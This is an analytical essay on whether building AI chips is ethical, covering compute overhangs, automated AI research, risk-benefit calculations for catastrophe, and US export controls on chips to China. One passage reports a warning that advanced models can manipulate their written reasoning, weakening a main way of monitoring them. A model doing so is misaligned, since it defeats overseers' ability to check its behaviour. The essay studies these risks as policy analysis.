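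These orders have not left OpenAI with idle chips. Semafor's *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* reported in 2026 that the company had shut down Sora, its video generator, to free compute for other work. According to the news site The Decoder, OpenAI now expects AGI to come through steady improvement rather than a single dramatic breakthrough. If that is right, overhangs are less of a worry, but Altman's original reason for hurrying is also weaker.

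### How likely is a large overhang?

AI Impacts, a research group, looked for overhangs in the history of other technologies and found no clear example. A reader objected that AI may be different because progress in most technologies is limited by research on the technology itself, whereas progress in AI may be limited by compute, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not labs pause.

Supply would also probably not keep growing 2.5-fold a year during a pause. Chipmakers build factories because they expect AI companies to buy the output, and they have been cautious about expanding even during the boom. If their most ambitious customers stopped training, chipmakers would probably invest less. However, much of the demand would remain, because labs would still need chips to run their existing models, and Epoch AI estimates that other users probably account for most of the world's AI compute.

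The supply of computing power is slow to rise or fall. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a significant factory upgrade takes about two years, and that Meta's giant Hyperion data centre will take four to five. A sudden, large increase in chips is therefore unlikely. But companies would be reluctant to abandon half-finished buildings, so new capacity would keep arriving long after a pause began.

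Customers would already be using the extra chips for chatbots, drug research and other AI work, so a lab that wanted them for training would have to outbid those customers or shut down some of its own products. It would also need engineers who could operate a cluster several times larger than any they had used before.

A short pause would create only a small overhang, since six months of growth at today's rate multiplies the supply of compute by about 1.6. The danger is greater if labs hold back for years while their suppliers keep expanding. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved its safety problems well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). In a 2023 essay, Altman had suggested that the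 most advanced projects might eventually agree to limit the growth of compute used for new models. A hardware company that wants such an agreement to last should be willing to slow its own expansion, or at least support limits on how quickly labs could scale up afterwards.

### Would automated researchers run out of compute?

Labs already use AI to build better AI. Kahn reported that by August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agent work for every workday of human labour, and its median researcher was spending over $600 a day on compute to run the agents. If AI took over all of this work, each generation could build the next one faster. Researchers call the extreme case, in which years of progress take months or less, an intelligence explosion.

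*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on software improvements that labs could make with the chips they already have, because factories and data centres take years to build and new hardware would probably come too late to contribute much. The paper estimates that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens, or small pieces of text, a day. In one benchmark, models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks of up to a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million automated researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million. A lab with twice as many chips could run twice as many. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

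But researchers need experiments as well as ideas, and experiments use compute too. A million automated researchers with only enough compute for ten large experiments a month would still get only ten large-scale results a month. Clever researchers might, though, choose better experiments or learn as much from smaller ones.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far thinking can replace compute. They used data on wages, compute prices, staff and compute use at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in compute per worker when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. Labs can readily replace compute with workers if the value is above 1, but if it is below 1 they need both, and a shortage of compute would eventually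 hold back any number of automated researchers.

The two models produced opposite results. The simpler one yielded an elasticity of 2.58, which implies that a lab would use about six times as much compute per worker if relative wages doubled. The other assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. Its estimate was indistinguishable from zero, meaning that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments. The results differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, but frontier models grew so quickly that an experiment at that scale became more expensive.

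Whitfill and Wu had only 27 data points and no direct figures for how much compute each lab used for research. They assumed that it was always a third of what the lab used for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for 2024, in which OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. The size of the ratio wouldn't matter much if it stayed constant, but the result could be badly wrong if it changed over time.

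Chan and colleagues call the evidence on whether compute would limit progress "mixed". Leaving that limit aside, they use earlier estimates to calculate how quickly software would improve after AI research was fully automated. Each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the last, and progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. For two of the three research fields behind this calculation, the margin of error includes the possibility that progress would fade instead. The data also come from years when compute was growing quickly, so some gains attributed to software may have depended on new chips, and the acceleration would be weaker with fixed hardware.

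Cunningham and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to estimate how close the software feedback loop is to sustaining itself. They calculate that progress would keep accelerating by itself if a one-point improvement on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities raised research productivity by at least 15%. Since coding agents appeared, the increase has been around 9%, roughly 60% of that threshold, although it seems to be rising.

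Hardware adds a slower feedback loop, in which better AI earns money that buys more chips, which are then used to make better AI. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the strengths of the loops add up, so hardware sales could help push the total past the threshold even if software alone fell short. Other models leave this out. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) expressly sets aside the possibility that a shortage of compute for training or experiments could prevent an explosion.

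Extra chips don't slow an AI takeoff, whether or not labs need more experiments. If labs do need them, a limited supply of chips usefully slows AI progress, and each extra chip weakens that limit. If AI systems can do research with few experiments, limiting chips would do less to prevent an intelligence explosion, although it would still limit how many of those systems a lab could run.

### Training chips, inference chips and interconnects

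Which hardware would speed up AI research the most depends on whether large experiments are the bottleneck. If they are, training chips and fast interconnects would matter most, because those experiments need big clusters. If automated researchers can replace experiments with more thinking, the inference chips that run them would matter more.

An inference company therefore can't assume that its products are harmless because they don't train models, especially as inference also generates training data. But inference chips are more likely to have ordinary uses than the largest training systems. Creative Strategies' *The AI Infrastructure Gigacycle*, a market analysis, predicts that training will favour the most powerful chips, while inference can use a much wider range, including small processors outside data centres. For example, a cheap chip that runs a translation model in a phone adds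 almost nothing to a frontier lab's research.

Interconnects are closely tied to the frontier, since few customers outside it need to join 100,000 chips together. They make larger training runs practical and so bring more capable models sooner. Their effect on later research is harder to predict. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, if the largest training run grows tenfold while research compute stays the same, a lab can run only a tenth as many experiments at that scale. In practice, faster links also help with the experiments, and revenue from successful models pays for more research chips, so interconnects probably speed up research overall.

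### Advancing protective technologies first

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that people should try to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. This idea is known as differential technology development. A world that gets a vaccine before an engineered virus is safer than one that gets the virus first, even if each world eventually has both. In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues described three kinds of technology worth advancing early: those that make a risky technology safer, those that defend against it, and those that can replace it.

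It is hard to say whether general AI chips make advanced AI safer or more dangerous, because they speed up both safety research and the capabilities work that makes that research necessary. Altman wrote in 2023 that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should increase, and giving everyone more chips does not increase it.

More capable AI could help attackers more than defenders. Chan and colleagues point out that defences often depend on physical work that AI can't speed up much. Suppose that designing a virus or a vaccine takes ten months, and that making and distributing the vaccine takes another twelve. An attacker could design two viruses in the time it takes to design and deliver one vaccine. If AI cuts each design to a month, the vaccine arrives after thirteen months instead of twenty-two, but the attacker can design thirteen viruses in that time. Computer security is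 more balanced, because attackers and defenders both work largely in software, but organisations can still be slow to install fixes.

According to Kahn, Pachocki wrote that the need for defensive systems was the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly. Kahn called this circular, since it means responding to the dangers of powerful AI by building more powerful AI. The argument makes some sense for a careful lab that expects reckless rivals to build such models anyway, but less for a chipmaker that also supplies those rivals.

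More compute could help with some safety work. Cheaper inference, for example, would let labs use more AI systems to monitor their agents. But Pachocki warned that one of the main monitoring methods, reading a model's written reasoning, is becoming less reliable because advanced models can manipulate what they write. Extra chips won't fix that unless researchers find a better method.

A hardware company can protect people more by deciding who gets some of its compute than by adding to the total supply. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could allocate compute to safety research and to treatments for neglected diseases, and a supplier could reserve capacity for the same purposes. Nvidia has made such a pledge to British safety researchers, but it is worth only about $50 million a year, or roughly 0.01% of the company's data-centre revenue, annualised from the latest quarter.

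Such gifts achieve most when they pay for work that labs have little reason to do. Research that makes models follow instructions more reliably may improve safety, but it also makes them easier to sell, and labs can use the revenue to buy more chips. Tools that let outsiders check how a data centre is being used are a better choice, because they help people enforce limits without making models more capable.

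## How can benefits be weighed against catastrophic risk?

Computing power that brings advanced AI sooner also brings its benefits sooner. Some benefits and harms are already measurable, but the largest ones depend on AI that nobody has built yet. People can still weigh them by asking how much risk is worth taking to get advanced AI earlier. Those who argue for accepting very high risks usually compare having advanced AI now with never having it. A chip venture only changes when it arrives, which justifies far less risk.

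### What AI has done so far

Some of the best evidence for AI's benefits in medicine comes from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening in about 106,000 women. The researchers reported in The Lancet in January 2026 that screening with AI caught 81% of the women's cancers, compared with 74% without it. The rest came to light between screenings. Radiologists also had 44% fewer readings to do with AI.

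Drugs designed with AI are further from reaching patients. In 2025 the biotech company Insilico Medicine published a trial of rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal lung disease. The company had used AI to find the drug's target and design the molecule. Over 12 weeks, average lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres in those on a placebo. But only 71 people took part, and the larger trials that must follow take years, even with faster chips.

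Outside medicine, the European weather centre ECMWF began running an AI forecasting model alongside its conventional one in February 2025. ECMWF found the AI model up to 20% better on some measures, and each AI forecast uses about a thousandth of the energy of a conventional one.

There is also evidence that AI helps people outside rich countries and firms. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, studied nearly 40,000 patient visits. Clinicians who had an AI assistant checking their work made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. But the study found no clear difference in how patients felt afterward, and OpenAI has an interest in the result. OpenAI also reported that by May 2025 ChatGPT use was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest.

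The Swedish screening software and the European weather model are small by the standards of frontier labs, so they provide little support for building clusters with 100,000 chips. The Kenyan study is better evidence for frontier AI, because the assistant used a general model from a leading lab.

AI has also become much cheaper, mostly because of better software. Stanford's *AI Index* for 2025 found that the cost of running a model as good as the original ChatGPT fell 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024, while hardware of a given performance became only about 30% cheaper each year. A chip founder who promises cheap AI for everyone can therefore deliver only a modest part of the savings.

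The same goes for energy. Google reported that a typical text request to its Gemini model used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, one thirty-third of the figure a year earlier. Much of that improvement came from software too, but electricity use at Google's data centres still rose 27% in 2024.

### What it already costs

The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total. It expected their use to more than double by 2030, to just under 3% of the total. That share is small, but data centres cluster in a few places, and the people who live there bear most of the burden.

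PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in the eastern United States, holds auctions to secure enough power plants for future years. Its independent market monitor calculated that existing and expected data centres added about $23 billion to the cost of the three auctions held between July 2024 and December 2025, nearly half the total. Customers pay this through their bills. But new demand doesn't always raise prices. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that American states where demand grew fastest between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price rises, because more customers shared the fixed cost of the grid. Whether a data centre's neighbours pay more depends largely on how much spare capacity the grid has and how regulators divide the bill.

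In Memphis, xAI powered its first large cluster with gas turbines near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood that already had polluted air. Environmental lawyers counted as many as 35 turbines, which ran for about a year without air permits because local officials treated them as temporary. In July 2025 the county approved 15 of them.

Chipmakers' demand for memory harms people who never use AI. The market researcher IDC forecast in February 2026 that the memory shortage would cut smartphone shipments by about 13% that year, with the cheapest phones affected most. For many people in poor countries, a cheap phone is the only way to use AI.

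These harms are real but ordinary. Regulators can charge data centres for new power lines, and companies can build cleaner plants. The harms are a reason to build carefully and compensate the people affected, but they would not by themselves justify stopping. The case against building depends mainly on the risk of catastrophe.

### The moral case for speed

About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing. If advanced AI would lead to medicine that could save many of them, every day of delay causes deaths, even though nobody can name the people who would have lived.

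In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Matthew Barnett (2026) bases his case on the faster medical progress, much greater prosperity and wider choice of products that he expects AI to bring to billions of people now alive. When critics ask why he doesn't consider the next billion years instead, he answers that almost nobody makes other decisions that way. Barnett co-founded an AI start-up, Mechanize, so he has a commercial interest in speed, though that doesn't affect whether his argument is sound. The argument works only if the risk is fairly low, because an AI catastrophe would kill the same billions of people.

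Jensen Huang argues that the danger isn't there. In September 2026 he urged companies to press on despite warnings from other industry leaders, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* (2026). He called predictions of catastrophe by 2030 irresponsible and said there was "a 0% chance" that the world would end that year, according to Hong's *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (2026). But he accepted that safety concerns were legitimate and said the industry should go "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should".

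That last phrase leaves open how fast is too fast. A few weeks earlier, Huang had said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt it was out of control. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) contrasted that advice with his new call to go as fast as possible "irrespective of anyone else". The two are compatible if Huang thinks no lab is out of control, but then his call for speed depends on that judgement.

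Even if Huang is right about 2030, his forecast covers only about four years, and chips and factories built now will help to train models after that. It also does not rule out a disaster that kills a billion people without ending the world. Nvidia does not need to claim that the risk is zero to defend its sales. It could argue that the risk is small and outweighed by the benefits, an argument Nick Bostrom has examined in detail.

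*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Without surgery, the disease will eventually kill the patient. Building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might likewise kill everyone, but without it everyone now alive will die anyway. Bostrom also says a pause could backfire by coming too early, moving the work to less careful countries, or leading to a permanent ban enforced by an oppressive global authority.

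Bostrom's paper considers only the interests of people who already exist. In the LessWrong discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic predicted that people would quote the paper's conclusions and forget what it had left out. Bostrom replied that he didn't claim this viewpoint was the correct one, only that it might be part of a more complete view. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström read the paper as a case for rushing ahead and called such a position abhorrent in the present circumstances.

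### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation shows how much extra risk an earlier date could justify. It counts only lives, and gives each the same weight:

limit on added risk = deaths per year × share AI could prevent × years gained / people alive

If 8.2 billion people are alive, 60 million die each year, and advanced AI could prevent half of those deaths, then getting the technology a year sooner would save 30 million people, or about 0.37% of the population. A year's acceleration is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the chance of everyone dying by less than about 0.37 percentage points.

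On the same assumptions, a venture that brings AI forward by 6 days would save about 490,000 people. That benefit would outweigh the expected harm only if the venture raised the risk of catastrophe by less than about 0.006 percentage points, or 6 chances in 100,000. Nobody can measure a risk that small, so the founder would have to estimate it by reasoning about how AI might go wrong.

The death and population figures are rounded statistics, but the share of deaths that AI could prevent is a guess. The calculation also assumes that the new medicine reaches everyone at once. The table shows how the limit changes with different guesses.

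| Assumption | Limit for one year | Limit for 6 days |
|---|---|---|
| AI could prevent half of all deaths | 0.37 points | 0.006 points |
| AI could prevent all deaths | 0.73 points | 0.012 points |
| AI could prevent a tenth of deaths | 0.07 points | 0.0012 points |
| AI could prevent half, but each person saved gains 10 years while each person killed loses 40 | 0.09 points | 0.0015 points |

The risk that acceleration adds depends on how dangerous advanced AI would be and how much safer another year of work would make it. If the chance of everyone dying is 10% and each year of preparation removes a tenth of the remaining risk, arriving a year early adds about one percentage point, nearly three times the limit. If the chance is only 1%, the same acceleration adds 0.1 points and is worth it. People who agree about the value of medicine can therefore reach opposite conclusions about speed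 if they disagree about either number.

A chip company may speed up new medicines and dangerous AI by different amounts. Extra chips do little to shorten a clinical trial, but a lab can use them immediately to train a more capable model. If six days' worth of extra chips brings dangerous AI forward by six days but new medicines by only three, the limit on acceptable risk is half what it would be if both came six days sooner.

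### Now, later or never

Bostrom's paper contains a far more permissive figure than 0.37 points. Without superintelligence, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give an average of about 1,400 more years. If *x* is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

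(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives instead, the limit would be 33%.

These figures are so high because Bostrom's simplest model allows only two options, superintelligence now or never. Someone who waits a year in that model gives up 1,360 years of expected life, but in the break-even calculation they still get the benefits if they survive the year. Hardly any chip founder decides whether humanity will ever have superintelligence, so the 97% figure has almost no bearing on whether to start a chip company.

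Bostrom's later models let people wait while safety improves. In the simplest of these, the best delay is

*t* = (1 / *r*) × ln[ *p* × (*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ]

where *p* is the risk of launching today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are yearly death rates before and after superintelligence. If the formula gives a negative number, the model recommends launching at once. With Bostrom's death rates, it produces these delays:

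| Risk of launching today | Safety work removes 1% of the risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

The longest delay is in the middle of the table, where safety work progresses at a moderate rate. If safety work achieves almost nothing, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls, and if it succeeds quickly, a short wait is enough.

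However, the model greatly overestimates how much a delay of a few years would harm existing people. To give people an average of 40 more years, Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of them would die each year, or 205 million next year. The actual number is about 62 million, or 0.76%, because most people now alive will die decades from now. With that rate in the formula, the best delay for a 20% risk and 10% progress rises from 8 months to about 11 years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because the death rate of today's population will rise as it ages.

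Bostrom also expects safety work to go fastest just after the first superintelligent system exists, when researchers can study the system itself. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that labs should reach that point quickly and then pause before using the system widely. The first half supports selling more chips now. The second half works only if somebody can make the labs pause, and a supplier that profits from further orders has little reason to help. Bostrom also warns that a pause could create a compute overhang.

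### Which benefits can justify the risk

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of extinction people should accept for faster economic growth. He values a year of life in the United States at about six times what the average person consumes in a year. If AI made the economy grow 10% a year, using it for a year would therefore be worth an extinction risk of up to about 1.7% (10% divided by 6).

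How long to keep taking the risk depends on how much people value extra money once they are rich. One common assumption is that doubling someone's income adds the same amount of well-being however rich they are. Under that assumption, Jones found that people should use a technology with a 1% yearly risk of extinction for 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, with a one in three chance of extinction over that time. If well-being instead has an upper limit, they should stop after about four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4%.

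In a second model, AI poses a one-time risk of extinction at the start. With a ceiling on well-being, the highest acceptable risk for 10% growth is 4.9%. Even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 7.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, the limit rises to 29%, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption.

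This suggests that cheap entertainment and more convenient software can't justify much danger, however much customers pay for them, but that medicine might. A chip company that defends itself by pointing to medicine should therefore be able to say how much of its output goes to medical work.

Like Bostrom's 97%, Jones's figures compare using AI with never using it, and he acknowledges that waiting for better safety might be wiser. In *‘The AI Dilemma’*, Houlden (2024) added the option of waiting to the model. After correcting an error in his code in August 2025, he found that pausing was the best choice under some settings.

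### If risk depends on preparation

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, distinguishes the danger of having a powerful model in use, which grows every month, from the danger of building a stronger one, which depends on how much stronger it is. Unless researchers use the extra time to make models safer, slowing development prolongs the first danger without reducing the second.

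Gan's main scenario covers the period from AI that can do all of a lab's programming to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. At full speed, this takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control. Both figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. If a lab instead puts all its compute into safety research first, then follows the same development path up to a year late, the chance of catastrophe drops to 8% and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

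By the break-even calculation, a year's delay is as bad for existing people as a 0.37-percentage-point risk of everyone dying. In Gan's scenario, a year's delay lowers the risk of losing control of AI by 67 percentage points. Losing control need not kill everyone, but the delay would still be worth it if more than about one in 180 losses of control did. However, if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could bring the risk under his limit within the time allowed, and a lab would have to choose between a longer delay and a greater risk.

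Hardware suppliers could take some encouragement from Gan's model. In the model, compute quadruples each year, so a lab that starts a year late can follow the original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety. More chips therefore make a careful delay easier. But this holds only if a rule stops labs from using the extra chips to go faster, and most suppliers aren't asking for such a rule.

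### If future generations count

The break-even calculation leaves out people who haven't been born yet. About 130 million people are born each year, and if that rate holds, counting only the next century of births adds 13 billion people whose lives a catastrophe would prevent. The break-even increase in risk for a year's acceleration then falls from 0.37 percentage points to 0.14.

Looking much further ahead, Bostrom (2003) argued in *Astronomical Waste* that if humanity eventually settles other star systems, each second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives, even on a cautious estimate. He still concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and a delay of a few years would lose only a tiny fraction of what extinction would. He calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would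 be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

At that rate, getting AI a year sooner would justify at most 0.0000001 percentage points of added risk, nearly four million times less than the limit when only existing people are counted. Almost any venture that speeds up AI would fail this test unless it also made AI safer or protected people from another extinction threat.

Barnett objects that such enormous numbers make everyone now alive count for almost nothing. The objection is serious, since few people would let their own parents die to slightly improve the odds of settling a distant galaxy. But one can reject Bostrom's sum without ignoring the future. Most people care about their grandchildren, and the century-long version already cuts the limit by more than half.

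Jones found one case where caring more about the future favours taking risks. If AI permanently lowers the death rate, all later generations live longer too, and the acceptable risk can exceed 90%. But this is again a choice between AI now and no AI ever. If a safer version could extend lives just as much a few years later, future generations would have good reason to prefer it.

### Consent and fairness

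A heart patient can choose whether to have surgery, but nobody has asked the 8.2 billion people whom advanced AI might kill whether they accept the risk, and most of them have no say over what a lab trains or a chipmaker sells. Supporters of faster development can reply that people who are dying haven't agreed to a delay either. Either choice puts people at risk without their consent, so consent can't settle how fast AI should advance, but it does affect who should decide. Governments that answer to voters have a better claim to decide than companies that answer to shareholders, even though one country's voters can't speak for the rest of the world.

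Private decisions are also likely to lean towards risk. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, but that selfish people who care mainly about their own survival should accept more. And if 20 potential founders each make an honest but imperfect estimate of the danger, those who go ahead will tend to have underestimated it. Bostrom and two colleagues named this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016. A founder who learns that well-informed people have declined to build something similar should take their refusals as evidence of the danger.

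Bostrom argues that developing AI faster is fairer, since the old, the sick and the poor have the least to lose and the most to gain. Jones also notes that poor people would accept more risk for a higher standard of living. But this assumes that the benefits reach them soon. Effective HIV treatment arrived in rich countries in 1996, yet seven years later only about 100,000 of the more than four million people who needed it in sub-Saharan Africa were receiving it. A company that wants to help the poorest patients could probably save more lives by shortening such delays than by selling chips a few days earlier.

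Fairness also raises a problem with the break-even calculation, which treats a 0.37% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 30 million people. Any one person's odds of dying are about the same in both cases, but Jones points out that many people think losing everyone at once is worse, so they would set the limit lower.

### What a dual-use review would ask

A founder could do all these calculations and still not know which numbers to believe. In one of Bostrom's models, developers who don't know how risky their system is test it repeatedly and use the results to decide whether to launch or keep working. This works better than fixing any launch date in advance. Biologists have long used a similar approach for experiments that could help someone start an epidemic.

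In 2001 Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile added a gene to the mousepox virus. The altered virus killed mice, including some that had been vaccinated, and readers of the published paper worried that someone could do the same with smallpox. The philosophers Seumas Miller and Michael Selgelid examined such cases in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-Use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences* (2007). They listed kinds of experiment that deserve special scrutiny, such as those that make a germ more contagious or harder to treat. Most biological research would not need it. They rejected leaving the decision to individual scientists, and also rejected leaving it entirely to the government.

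The United States adopted a detailed version of this approach in May 2024. Federally funded researchers had to check whether their project involved a listed germ or toxin and could produce a listed dangerous result. If so, a committee at their institution reviewed the project and prepared a plan to reduce the risk, which the funding agency had to approve. For work that might create a germ capable of causing a pandemic, reviewers also had to find that the benefits justified the risks and that no safer method would work as well. In May 2025 President Trump suspended federal funding for the most dangerous of these experiments and gave his science office 120 days to replace the policy, but the office missed the deadline.

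A comparable review of a chip venture would start with a list of features that need scrutiny. The list would include interconnects for clusters of 100,000 chips and any invention that lets the whole industry produce much more compute. It probably wouldn't include a cheap inference chip for phones. Reviewers would ask what the likely buyers could do with the product that they can't do now, how much sooner it would lead to more capable AI, and what evidence the founders have about the added risk.

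The requirement to look for a safer method could be the most useful part. If the founders promise better drugs and weather forecasts, reviewers could ask whether systems sized for hospitals and universities would provide most of the same benefits. If the product makes sense only for training the largest models, the founders should defend those models on their merits. The venture would also need a written plan stating which findings would make it stop or change the design, and a new review whenever its main customers changed.

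The comparison has limits. Biologists can check a germ against a list of dangerous ones, but there is no agreed list of dangerous uses for compute. The American policy was also enforced through federal funding, which most chip start-ups don't need. Investors could demand a review instead, but they would profit from a favourable answer, so the reviewers should own no shares in the venture and be free to publish their findings.

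A chip takes years to design, so reviewers could work while engineers do. This answers an objection founders may raise, that a review would delay the benefits it is meant to weigh. Even if a venture that would advance AI by 6 days had to wait two months for an answer, the wait would delay only that 6-day gain, and AI as a whole wouldn't arrive two months later.

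## Does it matter who gets the chips?

Buyers can use the same chips for very different things, so the ethics of a sale depends partly on who is buying. The most heated argument is over China, whose access to AI chips American officials treat as a security threat. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says that leaving the Chinese market mostly helps Nvidia's Chinese competitors. Estimates of China's chipmaking capacity suggest that large sales would add far more to the country's computing power than they would take from its chipmakers. But some of the worst uses of American technology don't need advanced chips, and suppliers face similar questions about customers at home.

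### Export controls since 2022

An export control is a law requiring government permission to send listed goods or technology abroad. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences for AI chips bound for China if they exceeded limits on both calculating speed and the speed of their links to other chips. The rule blocked Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had slower links but calculated about as fast. The Chinese lab DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

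BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the test for links between chips. Nvidia responded with the H20, which does about 15% as many calculations per second as an H100 but reads its memory faster, so it is well suited to running trained models. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 too, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. The administration reversed this decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the three months to October.

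In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, which is nearly seven times as fast as the H20, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. BIS changed its rules to match in January 2026. It would judge applications one by one, and the sales could not reduce supply to American customers or exceed half the volume sold to them. By late February BIS had licensed small quantities, but Nvidia had earned nothing from them and didn't know whether China would let the chips in.

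The newest controls also deal with chips that never enter China. A Chinese company can rent Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre and use them over the internet. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from using such arrangements to get around the limits on physical shipments. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to supply a data centre if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries.

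Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 or H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Data centres already above it have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.

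### Huang's case for selling

In April 2026, Huang defended chip sales to China on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, with Patel arguing the other side. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) goes through the conversation claim by claim. Mowshowitz severely criticizes Huang's position despite owning Nvidia shares.

Huang's main argument is that developers adapt their models to the chips they have, so Chinese labs that use Nvidia's chips produce models that run best on American hardware. If the United States cuts them off, they will adapt their models to Huawei's chips instead. Many Chinese labs let anyone download their models, so customers in the Middle East and poorer countries would then have a reason to buy Huawei's hardware too. Huang said it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first.

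He also argued that withholding chips wouldn't hold China back. By his figures, China makes 60% of the world's mainstream chips and has half the world's AI researchers. He said it also has enough electricity to make up for weaker chips by using more of them. He agreed that the United States should stay ahead, but thought it could do that by keeping Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, for itself and selling older chips abroad.

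Patel asked about Mythos, an Anthropic model that is dangerously good at finding flaws in software, and what would happen if a Chinese lab built something similar. Huang answered that American and Chinese researchers should talk and agree on what not to use AI for.

Huang's software argument has some force. Nvidia's success owes much to programmers who learned CUDA and didn't want to start again, and export controls give Chinese chipmakers customers they might otherwise have had to compete for. Huang could also have made a point about fairness. Most Chinese buyers are companies, hospitals and universities with ordinary purposes, and a ban on sales to the whole country treats them all as suspects.

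### The case against

Mowshowitz's main reply is that chips are scarce. Nvidia and Huawei can each sell every chip they make, so an Nvidia sale to China sends it a chip that somebody else would have bought and doesn't take a customer from Huawei. Two H200s, for example, contain about as much high-bandwidth memory as one B300, which can do at least as many calculations as the pair. While memory is short, making two H200s for China could mean making one fewer B300 for everyone else.

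Mowshowitz also doubts that chips tie developers down as firmly as Huang says, because Anthropic runs the same models on three kinds of chip. He expects Beijing, which wants to make its own chips, to block Nvidia's sales whenever they threaten Huawei. What happened to the H20 supports that prediction.

Mowshowitz welcomed talks about Mythos but thought nobody could verify a promise not to use AI for cyberattacks. Even if the Chinese government kept its word, North Korea could download a Chinese model and use it for attacks.

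Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, bases his case for keeping advanced chips from China on timing. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), he argued that building AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips. If China couldn't get them, the United States and its allies would have such AI first, and they might use it to build better AI and extend their lead. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he wrote that China is several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity, and that somebody will probably build very powerful AI in those years. He especially fears an autocratic government that uses such AI to control its own people and overpower other countries. He has compared the chip trade to arming North Korea with nuclear weapons. Huang called this kind of comparison "lunacy" on the podcast.

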